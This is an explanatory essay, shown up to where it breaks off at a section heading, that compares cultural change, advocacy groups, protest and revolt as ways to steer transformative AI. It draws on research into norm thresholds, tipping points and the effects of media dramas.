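# Slow cultural change, protest or revolt: which could steer the transition to transformative AI?

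## The claim and the routes it is compared with

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People disagree about whether anyone can influence its arrival, and by what means. One hope, common in the arts, is for slow cultural change, in which new norms, stories and tastes gradually determine what people accept or refuse from the technology, without anyone needing to march, strike or riot. The alternatives are small groups that develop ideas and try to persuade influential people, organised protest, and revolt. All four are older than AI, and the main evidence for comparing them is their record with earlier technologies and causes.

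### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" goes back to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky used it in 2016 for possible future systems that would bring about a change at least as big as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Most readers took this to mean something much smaller than he intended. To correct them, Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. In these charts, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution dwarfs those around the Black Death and the two world wars. Economists have since taken up the definition, and *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford University, adds the condition that the transition would happen much faster than the earlier ones.

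Transformative AI need not think like a person. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) focus on whether it brings "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. They also point out that a technology can transform one part of life and leave the rest of the economy much as it was. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy in this way, but they are a limited precedent for AI because AI is spreading through offices, studios and laboratories at once.

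At the end of 2026 AI has not yet changed the economy on such a scale, but its abilities are growing fast, and unevenly. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. A language model had resolved its first fairly well-known problem only six months before, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI now finish 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The models' judgment lags behind these abilities. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests for it, its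 staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is still accelerating. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

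### What would count as steering

Steering a technology means changing whether it is built and used, how fast, by whom or for what purpose, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

The most drastic route is to stop the transition. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher M. M. Maas for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, describes technologies that states or firms gave up although many people at the time thought them inevitable. For instance, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

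Delay is a more modest aim, and more widely discussed for AI. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. The call was only an attempt at delay, and METR's review of Anthropic ended in late October, too soon to tell whether anything slowed down.

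People can also change what a technology is used for or who controls it. The contract that ended the American screenwriters' strike of 2023 did some of both. According to The Audience Agency, it left writers rather than studio managers in charge of how AI is used, without banning it. Control matters more where the public has little of it, and an international panel of experts concluded in 2026 that people have had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI, according to Lucy Smith's summary, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. Even inspectors invited by a company depend on it. METR notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

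Compensating the losers is a borderline case under the definition, since it changes who pays but not how the machines run. It still counts here because a displaced worker may care more about an income than about the machine, and because an employer who has to pay for each job lost will probably adopt the machine more slowly.

These outcomes differ so much in difficulty that we learn little from hearing that a movement "worked" unless we know which outcome it sought. For example, a campaign can fail to stop a technology but still win a pension for the people that technology displaces.

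Much of what people in the arts say about culture and AI is about helping people adjust to AI rather than steering it. The media artist Refik Anadol and Karel Komarek (2023) call for a revolution in humanity's attitudes towards AI, and explicitly not in the technology. An expert writing for the Imagining the Digital Future Center wants balanced stories in the media because they prepare people emotionally for change and hold society together while it happens. ArtsProfessional, a British magazine, similarly argues that cultural institutions can be places where society works through questions of value, fear and responsibility. All of this might make the transition easier to bear, but a society could adjust calmly to whatever the laboratories release without steering the transition. The stronger claim worth testing is that changed attitudes alter what companies build and what people do with it.

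### The four routes and their borders

Slow cultural change is a gradual shift in norms, stories, art and taste, without organised demands on a named opponent. A norm here is a shared rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who breaks it. Nobody has to coordinate the shift, though individuals may well work for it.

A club is a small, lasting, organised group that develops ideas and tries to persuade influential people, without relying on mass numbers. A famous example is the committee that Britain's opponents of the slave trade founded in 1787. Clubs overlap with what activists call the inside game, seeking change through jobs in companies and governments and through expert advice. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, advocates of AI safety have mostly worked this way. A lone official who argues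 for caution also plays the inside game, but without a club.

Organised protest puts a demand to a named opponent and backs it with numbers, publicity or disruption. It becomes direct action when protesters interfere with what they oppose, for example through a strike or blockade, instead of only asking others to act. Revolt is the collective use of force against property, employers or the state. It ranges from machine breaking, as by the English Luddites in 1811–1812, to revolution.

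Whether someone is making a demand, and of whom, is a better guide to which route an attempt belongs to than the medium used or the number of people involved.

A campaign for a pause in AI development might pay for a film. If the film ends with a request that viewers press a particular company or senator, it is a form of protest. If it only tells its story, its effect on viewers is cultural, but an organisation with demands brought it into being. Such a film is good evidence that people can shift stories on purpose. Because it would not exist without the campaign, it is no evidence that cultural change can do without campaigns.

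The 2023 screenwriters' strike was traditional direct action, though it looks cultural because the strikers were writers. They withheld their labour from named employers until they had a contract. If audiences later come to look down on machine-written scripts, that shift will be cultural, and partly due to the strike.

In 2025 Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories. He told Transformer that you pressure a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". A lone hunger striker has almost no organisation, and the fast interfered with nothing inside the building, but it still counts as protest because Trazzi had a demand, an opponent and a theory of how to put pressure on the company. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) also lists hunger strikes as a form of resistance to AI, alongside union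 bargaining and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Such sabotage goes beyond refusing to cooperate. Whether it counts as direct action or a mild form of revolt depends on whether damaging data is force against property.

A papal encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Unlike the hunger strike, it has one of the largest organisations on earth behind it and usually demands nothing of a named opponent. If it works, it does so by changing what believers approve of and condemn. That makes it slow cultural change, though its author is unusually well placed to bring it about. When the Vatican's diplomats then press governments for a treaty, they are playing the inside game.

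Drawing these borders carelessly would decide much of the argument in advance. Every successful movement eventually changes what people think is normal, so if cultural change were defined to include all of a movement's effects, it would come out ahead in every comparison. If the definition excluded anything an organised group had ever been involved in, there would be almost nothing left to test.

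### The argument in five premises

No single author sets out the case for slow cultural change in full. Put together from its parts, it needs five premises.

1. People can shift norms and stories on purpose. That norms change is obvious; the premise is that someone can aim the change.
2. Shifted norms bind those who build and use AI, even under competition. A company that disapproves of a product, but expects a rival to sell it next month, has a reason to sell it first.
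3. Slow cultural change achieves more than clubs, protest or revolt, or achieves as much at a lower cost in money, liberty and lives.
4. There is enough time. The new norms have to take hold before AI has changed society in ways that no one can practically reverse.
5. Culture stays independent of AI and its makers. If AI systems write much of what people read and watch, the companies that own them gain influence over the very attitudes that ought to restrain them.

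If only the third premise failed, culture could still steer AI, but no better than the other routes, and it would be sensible to use it alongside them. If any of the other four fails, culture does not steer AI at all. The whole argument is also less likely to hold than any single premise, because it needs all five. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, and treated them as independent, would put the whole argument at about 33%. But the premises are not independent. Slower AI progress, for example, would make it more likely both that there is enough time and that culture compares well with the other routes, so with each premise still at 80%, the right figure would be somewhat higher.

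Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. If it is true, the argument fails at its second premise, and clubs, protesters and rebels have no hope of steering the transition either. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, separates a strong form of the view, in which technology dictates social change, from a weak form, in which each influences the other but technical momentum is the stronger force. Against both he cites the historian Alex Roland, who holds that a technology opens a door and people still decide whether to walk through it. Roland writes about weapons, where the decision often lies with a few governments. With AI, the decision lies with millions of firms and customers, and any of them can adopt it without consulting the rest. Roland's metaphor therefore shows that adoption involves choice, but not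 that anyone can coordinate the choices.

Belief in determinism matters whether or not determinism is true. An essay on Technology and Society's site, *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief in technology as the driver of history has consequences of its own. Investors and ministers who think a technology is unstoppable will rush to be first, which makes it harder to stop. That belief is at least one plausible target for cultural work.

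The same paper by Jedlička poses a problem for the third premise. Jedlička agrees that people respond to AI according to how they interpret it, and he criticises predictions of a smooth slide into dependence on AI for leaving this out. But he adds that interpretations affect history when people organise to act on them, through groups that supply a common identity and goals. If he is right, slow cultural change prepares people for the other routes, and it is those routes that steer the transition. A defender of the cultural claim therefore needs cases in which a change in attitudes was enough by itself.

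### Judging causes from history

Such cases are hard to find because nobody can observe an attempt's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the attempt. Suppose a country bans some use of AI in 2030 after a long campaign, and would otherwise have banned it in 2032. The campaign's effect was to bring the ban forward by two years. To judge any of the four routes, we have to separate what people attempted, what happened afterwards, and how much the attempt contributed. Histories of social movements usually cover the first two well, but the third less well.

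Hindsight distorts the third. Maas observes that the public remembers weapons that were built and arms treaties that failed, while devices that nobody built are relegated to footnotes. When people do recall an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked, and that its sponsors would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance of success. Successful restraint then looks like no restraint at all, which makes the record of failure seem longer than it is.

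The opposite mistake, giving culture too much credit, is just as easy to make, because anyone looking for cultural causes will find them in most failed products. Electric cars rivalled petrol cars in the American market around 1900 and then lost out. One cultural explanation is that buyers found the petrol engine more manly and better suited to touring. But the electric car might well have lost even if buyers had not cared about manliness, because batteries of the period were heavy and gave cars a short range, and they were far behind petrol for most of the following century.

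Another obstacle is that the routes rarely operate one at a time. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, declared that its direct action had not achieved its goals. Protest researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with making insulation a far more prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Both could be right. Credit can't simply be divided between the routes either, because their counterfactual effects need not add up to 100 percent. If a club and a protest movement would each have won a law alone, removing either changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero. If the law needed both, removing either loses it, so each can claim all the credit.

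Finally, people choose their examples by how they ended. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technologies that someone delayed, held back or abandoned, and says that many still need much further analysis. Even if all of them were confirmed, the list could not show how often restraint works, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Activists choose in the same way. For example, the head of PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, takes hope from the abolition of the slave trade. Movements that changed few minds and vanished are unlikely to inspire anyone, but they must also be counted to judge how often movements succeed.

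Letters and minutes that record decision-makers' reasons at the time are less prone to these problems than memoirs. Researchers can also reduce the problems by comparing towns or countries that a movement reached with similar ones it did not, and by running experiments on how norms spread in small groups. Every route must also be judged over the same length of time. It would be unfair to credit culture with whatever changed over fifty years but judge a protest only by the law that parliament passed the following spring.

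## How norms change

Whether people can shift norms on purpose, as the first premise requires, depends on what holds norms in place. According to the review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri thinks people's expectations of one another hold them in place, because people prefer to follow a norm only as long as they have those expectations.

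Suppose the illustrators in a city avoid image generators. An illustrator who hates the software and would avoid it even if all her colleagues used it is acting on a private attitude. One who draws by hand because he always has is following a habit. The avoidance is a norm only if illustrators keep to it because their colleagues do and would think less of them for giving in. A law against image generators could work without any of these motives, because officials could enforce it even if everyone subject to it thought it silly. The distinction between norms and laws isn't sharp, though. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define norms by patterns of social approval and disapproval, and they count laws as norms that people have put into words.

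Opinion polls mostly measure attitudes. If 70% of readers told a pollster that they disliked machine-written novels, we still wouldn't know whether any of them would be embarrassed to read one on a train. Persuading people one at a time may leave a norm unchanged, because each person still expects the others to behave as before.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled how such expectations combine. His main example is a riot, but the model covers any yes-or-no choice that becomes more or less attractive as other people make it. His other examples include strikes, voting, the adoption of birth control in Korean villages, and walking out of a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

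In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first window still gets broken, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one participant.

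In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share acting at time t. The share acting at the next step is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(1%) is 2%, so the riot grows. In the altered crowd, F(1%) is 1%, so the riot stops there.

Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost the same. He found that the outcome is also fragile when thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. At most about six people riot until the spread of the thresholds (the standard deviation) passes about 12.2. The number then jumps to nearly 100, although the average hasn't changed.

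Chance can do the same to whole cities. If a city's population has thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, and 100 of its people gather at random, there is a 37% chance that nobody is willing to start a riot. In about half of all gatherings, either nobody riots or only one person does. Two cities with the same mix of people can therefore have different outcomes, and so could two countries whose citizens feel much the same about AI. If one country came to scorn machine-made films and the other didn't, that wouldn't show that their people had wanted different things.

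Real crowds may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds. That makes sense, because a person who occasionally acts a little early can prompt others who would otherwise have kept waiting.

### Hidden views

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Thresholds fall when private views change, often without anyone noticing, because people hide views that could get them into trouble. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Many norms persist because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that some norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

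Preference falsification explains how a long, quiet change can end in a sudden public one. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, two people had a threshold of 2. If one of them became a little angrier over several years, until that person's threshold was 1, an observer would see a single protester every year and then a hundred. Kuran's best-known case is the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised most of the people who lived under them.

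This theory is encouraging for anyone who hopes to change attitudes to AI through novels or films, since their work could be succeeding even after years without visible results. But the lack of results is just as compatible with failure, so artists can't use the theory to judge whether their work is having any effect.

Researchers can look for hidden views by comparing secret votes with public behaviour. La Ferrara (2025), in *Changing Harmful Norms*, describes a trial with more than 8,000 people in 141 communities in Somalia, where almost all girls undergo genital cutting, either the extremely invasive Pharaonic form or the milder Sunna form. At community meetings, participants voted secretly on whether to abolish the Pharaonic form and guessed how the others had voted. In some communities the researchers then announced the result. In the comparison group, 3.6% of daughters were uncut and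 had parents who planned to keep them uncut. The announcement raised this share by 3.2 percentage points, almost doubling it. The effect came from people who had underestimated how many of their neighbours wanted change. It was still small in absolute terms, and nearly nine in ten girls had undergone the milder cut or were due to.

In other communities the researchers asked people to declare their views publicly, as charities working against cutting often do. This had no clear effect overall. In about a fifth of communities, fewer people declared support for abolition than had voted for it, so some supporters kept quiet even at a meeting about the subject. Declarations worked better where participants already expected broad support. In those meetings 2.1% of daughters had the Pharaonic cut, against 4.9% in similar meetings without declarations. Where participants expected little support,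 the figures were 5.4% with declarations and 3.8% without, which suggests that making views public can backfire if people expect to be in a minority.

### Tipping points in the laboratory

Estimates from theory and case studies of how large a minority must be before the rest follow had ranged from 10% to 40%. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, every player met a random partner, both saw a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's choices and didn't know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name.

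The researchers then added people instructed to push a different name and never give it up. In the five groups where this committed minority made up 21% or less, it failed. On average, only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end, and players it had won over earlier drifted back. In the five groups where it made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

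A quarter can be enough because committed members never switch, while everyone else responds to recent experience. Some players happen to meet the new name unusually often, adopt it and pass it on to others. In the researchers' model of this process, the tipping point in a large population is 24.3% if players remember about a dozen past rounds. It is lower if they remember fewer, and it stays well below half even if they remember more than a hundred.

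A minority just short of the tipping point sees almost no results from its efforts. In Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, Centola says this can be disheartening and that members may give up without knowing how close they are.

The minority doesn't have to be sincere either, since the minority in the experiment was following instructions. Centola and colleagues point to research on the "50 Cent Party", people whom the Chinese government reportedly rewards for steering online discussion towards national pride and away from grievances. A company that sells AI could try to steer discussion of AI in the same way.

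Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Their experiment let every player meet every other, whereas an AI engineer mostly meets other engineers, among whom a view common in the wider population may be rare. A more serious limit is that the players didn't care which name won. They only wanted to agree, so they lost nothing by giving up the old name once enough others had. But a film studio that saves millions by using AI does care which norm prevails.

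Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, gave players such a stake. They divided 1,020 people into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members, and had random pairs choose between blue and green. At first blue paid everyone more. Then, one player after another, the payoffs changed until green was better for all. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, and it was heaviest for those who broke with the majority early. If b is what a player gains by choosing the better colour and p is the largest penalty, the tipping point is

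f = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

For example, when the gain is 40% of the largest penalty, the tipping point is 30%. Under the researchers' model, groups would switch if the tipping point was below about 35%. Otherwise they would remain stuck with blue even after everyone preferred green, which the researchers call a conformity trap. The model correctly predicted the outcome for 96% of the groups. When players could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, so the bad norm persisted.

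In this experiment everyone eventually gained from the new norm, but the formula also covers norms that cost their followers money, as when a company gives up a profitable AI product. The gain b is then negative and the tipping point rises above half. If following the norm costs 40% of the largest penalty, 70% must follow it before the rest will. If it costs more than the largest penalty, the tipping point is above 100%, and no number of followers is enough. The 25% tipping point from the naming game is therefore a poor guide to restraint among AI companies, though it may be a fair guide to taste and manners, where people mostly want to fit in.

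### Half-measures

People often have more than two options, and a compromise may be easier to adopt than a complete change. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025), in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, asked when a milder practice helps people abandon a harmful one. In their model, a person's payoff from a practice is its own merit minus the disapproval of everyone who does something else. The milder practice is a stepping stone if abandoning the harmful one directly would bring too much disapproval to be worthwhile, but switching to the milder practice first, and later abandoning that too, would bring little disapproval at each step compared with the benefit.

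For an intermediate step to work, abandoning a harmful practice all at once must generally bring more disapproval than doing it in two steps. Suppose a family would face 10 units of disapproval for abandoning the practice all at once. Two steps that bring 3 and 4 units might get the family there. If the steps bring 5 and 7, people either never leave the harmful practice or take the first step and stop there.

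In Somalia, nearly all girls who were cut before the 1990s underwent the Pharaonic form, but most families then switched to Sunna within a few years. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (2021), an earlier version of the study, notes that the switch came after many human-rights campaigns, as religious leaders began to disavow the Pharaonic form and endorse Sunna. It also found signs that some communities might later abandon cutting altogether. But according to Duarte, who summarised the later analysis for Harvard, Sunna will probably persist unless someone intervenes. The intervention might not have to be large. In a simulation that La Ferrara presents, moving 10% of people from Sunna to no cutting was enough for the rest to follow.

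The 2023 screenwriters' contract was a half-measure that limited the use of AI without banning it. It might lead audiences and studios to expect more human work, or it might satisfy people who would otherwise have pressed for stronger limits.

### The life cycle of norms between states

Governments follow norms too. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how these norms spread in three stages. In the first, people they call norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments to adopt a new standard, usually working through an organisation. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker shaken by what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross, and through it won protection for the wounded and for medical staff in war. In the second stage, a cascade, more governments adopt the norm because they want to be respected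 members of the international community. In the third, the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone discusses it.

A cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, but some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. About 60 governments supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 backed the treaty that December. Which states adopt the norm also matters. Britain and France made landmines, so their support in mid-1997 probably counted for more than support from countries with no landmines to give up. The cascade went ahead even though the United States refused to join.

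This third is made up of governments that have already changed their minds, so it isn't comparable with the quarter in the naming game, who were people who would never change theirs. The one-third figure also comes mostly from norms that succeeded, and many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink mention the failed campaign against alcohol, whose organisers included many of the people who organised the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes.

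### Change without an organiser

Most of this research gives a committed minority a central role. Finnemore and Sikkink write that norms "do not appear out of thin air", and Leibo and colleagues argue that individuals acting alone cannot change what is appropriate among strangers, though deliberate collective action can. If so, slow cultural change and organised action may be stages of one process. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, and some of the campaigners broke windows and went on hunger strike. After 1930, countries did so without such pressure. Organisers elsewhere had by then spent eighty years changing attitudes, which a study of only the later countries would miss. Quiet changes in private views can also help organisers by lowering the threshold at which people will join them.

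Commitment does not always require an organisation. Andreoni and colleagues did not plant a committed minority in their groups, yet many of the groups changed. The people who went first were more willing to take risks and disliked conformity more. But these players had only one alternative to blue. In the naming game, players could have typed any name, and the committed people succeeded because they all pushed the same one. If each had pushed a personal favourite, no name would have come near 25%. Many people are uneasy about AI but disagree about what should replace current practice, so something has to bring them together on one answer. An organisation can do this, and perhaps a famous book or a pope could too.

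A stronger reply is that some norms drift with no organiser. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* holds that norm change often occurs spontaneously, and its examples of shifting norms include smoking in public, same-sex marriage and the handshake. Smoking and same-sex marriage are poor evidence for drift, since both had decades of campaigns and lawsuits behind them. The handshake is a better test. In early 2020 people in many countries stopped shaking hands within weeks, although there was no movement against handshakes. Health authorities did advise against them, so the change had some direction, but it hardly needed enforcing. In the terms of the formula, the gain from stopping was large, and the penalty for refusing a hand was small once everybody knew the reason. When fear of infection faded, so did the gain, and in many places the handshake came back.

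Norms can therefore drift when individuals benefit from the change. Someone who saves two hours a day by using AI at work has no such reason to stop, so this kind of drift is more likely to spread AI than to restrain it. The handshake is also weak evidence that people can shift norms on purpose, because nobody set out to abolish it. A better example would be a shift that someone intended but no organised group demanded.

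The theory behind European integration after the Second World War, as Finnemore and Sikkink describe it, was that officials from different countries would work together on technical tasks until trust became a habit and their loyalties shifted. The participants' norms would change gradually and without their intending it, though some of the planners hoped for this change. But the planners could arrange the joint work only because governments gave them institutions to do it in, so this approach to cultural change relied on working within government.

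## What stories and art can change

Researchers can measure the influence of television and radio dramas better than that of other works of art, because they can find out when a signal reached each town or choose who listens. Dramas also fit the first premise, that people can shift norms on purpose. A drama can show its audience a different way of living without making demands, and its makers have shifted a norm on purpose if they intended the change that follows.

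### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of reducing births, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. Over the same decades, most of the country began watching the Globo network's evening soap operas, or novelas. Across 115 of these novelas, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

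La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, asked whether the novelas caused some of the fall in births. They compared each area with itself before and after Globo's signal arrived, and used areas the signal had not yet reached to estimate how far births would have fallen anyway. They could do this because the signal spread slowly. Of 3,659 small areas, it covered 4 in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Just comparing areas with and without Globo would have been misleading, because the network reached the more developed parts of the country first, and families there were already smaller.

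This comparison would be misleading if Globo had tended to arrive just where births were about to drop. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), an earlier version of the study, tested for this and found that births in an area began to fall faster only once the signal arrived. Neither a future signal nor one in a neighbouring area predicted fewer births. Governments also gave out broadcasting licences as political favours, with no obvious regard to local birth rates, which makes such a bias less likely.

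The signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, according to the published figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). Among 1,000 women, that means about 95 births a year instead of 100. An extra 1.6 years of schooling for women had a similar effect. The signal explains about 7% of the decline in fertility. The effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women. It was insignificant among women under 25, who still had their first child at the usual age, while older women stopped having children sooner.

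A new television network also brings news, advertisements and another way to spend the evening, any of which might affect births. The best sign that the stories mattered is the names parents gave their children. In 33% of areas with a Globo signal, the 20 most popular names for newborns included that of a leading character in that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% of areas without the signal. Novela names tend to be unusual, so parents had probably taken them from the screen, although copying a name is easier than copying a family size. The arrival of SBT, a rival network that relied on Mexican and American imports, had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was also stronger among women close in age to that year's heroines.

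This evidence is unusually good because the signal spread slowly. Two economists credited the American reality show *16 and Pregnant* with cutting teenage births by 4.3% within 18 months, but the show had started everywhere at once, so they had to compare places where young people already watched a lot of MTV, the show's channel, with places where they watched little. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, pointed out that the places with many MTV viewers had larger black populations, and that births were falling at different speeds in different ethnic groups. When they allowed for this, the effect disappeared. They also found that the original method detected an "effect" of the show long before its first episode.

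It is less clear that anyone intended the Brazilian change. The military government promoted Globo to unify the country and control political information, and it cared more about populating remote regions than about family planning. Some writers were in trouble with the regime and used their plots to spread new values, such as women's independence. But the novelas did not explicitly address family planning, and the families in them were small partly because a plot about four or five households has no room for many children. So although Brazil is strong evidence that stories can change behaviour, it only weakly supports the idea that storytellers can choose what changes.

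### A radio drama with a purpose

Ten years after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the charity La Benevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), to promote reconciliation. Its two fictional communities stand for Hutus and Tutsis, whom the writers couldn't mention because of censorship. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace, defying leaders who want war.

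For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested *Musekeweya* for a year with 480 people in 12 communities. She paired similar communities and chose one of each pair at random to hear it, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month, research assistants brought drinks and a stereo and played four episodes to the group, since Rwandans usually listen to the radio together.

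At the end of the year, someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40% chance after hearing *Musekeweya*. Its listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences. Paluck classed these answers as perceptions of norms. The programme's direct lessons about the causes of violence and the nature of trauma mostly had no effect, and on two points listeners moved further from what it taught. They became less likely to think that traumatised people can recover. In group discussions, they were also more likely than the health audience to blame violence on "evil people", a view the programme was trying to correct.

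Paluck also watched how people behaved. At a farewell party, her team gave each community a stereo with a set of cassettes and quietly took notes while people decided how to share it. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing it to the local official, and everyone agreed. People in the reconciliation groups argued more, raising seven dissenting opinions across six communities, compared with one across the six health groups.

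These are small numbers from a single conversation in each place, and nobody knows how long the change lasted. Some of Paluck's questions about norms, such as whether it is naive to trust people, also sound like questions about personal opinion. The two audiences agreed equally that there was mistrust in their own communities. The drama probably changed what people felt able to say and do in company more than it changed how they saw their neighbours. It is still the clearest case here of people setting out to shift norms with a story and partly succeeding.

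The same technique can serve a bad cause. Before and during the genocide, the radio station RTLM mixed talk and jokes with incitement against Tutsis, and an international tribunal later convicted its founders. Paluck cites research suggesting that many killers acted less from personal hatred than because officials, neighbours and the media had made killing seem acceptable.

### Hearing that others have heard

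Paluck's groups listened together, so each person learned what was in the story and that the neighbours had heard it too. The second can matter more. A broadcast can create common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. A woman who learns privately that most people in her town support women in politics may still keep quiet if she thinks everyone else believes that most people don't. Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, give this as a reason why correcting people's beliefs one at a time may not change what they do.

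The political scientist Eric Arias separated the two effects in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican village of about 2,500 people. He worked with UNESCO and a local organisation on an hour-long audio drama about a loving husband who becomes violent. It included the message that the people of Quialana thought it wrong to beat women. A loudspeaker on the town hall broadcast the drama, but hills blocked the sound from some of the houses. Anyone within earshot could listen, and Arias invited a random selection of households there to hear it together at a meeting. He gave the drama on CD to randomly chosen households out of earshot and let them think that few others had it. The other households out of earshot received nothing.

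Over the next few days, interviewers questioned 340 people. Those who had received the CD answered much like those who had received nothing. Compared with them, people invited to the meeting were 20 percentage points more likely both to sign a petition for a support group for abused women and to say they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour being beaten. They were also more likely to think that the community saw the violence as a serious problem. About three-quarters of the invited households stayed away from the meeting, though many of them could hear the loudspeaker at home. In *How Media Influence Social Norms*, a summary for a research network, Kumar concludes that a public broadcast can be enough without a meeting. Arias's own results were more mixed, with stronger evidence for the meeting on what people said they would do.

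Because the hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker, the two parts of the village may have differed in ways Arias did not measure. His sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the CD. But his finding fits the Somali trial described earlier, in which announcing the result of a secret vote changed what some families planned for their daughters.

If Arias is right, an artist who wants to change norms around AI should care whether viewers know that others are watching, as well as how many people watch. It also matters who those others are. Gonzalez-Torres (2022) suggests in *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* that local media may influence norms especially strongly because what they report becomes common knowledge within a community. A play that everyone in an AI engineer's office has seen might do more to change her behaviour at work than a series that the whole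 country discusses.

### A hundred million viewers

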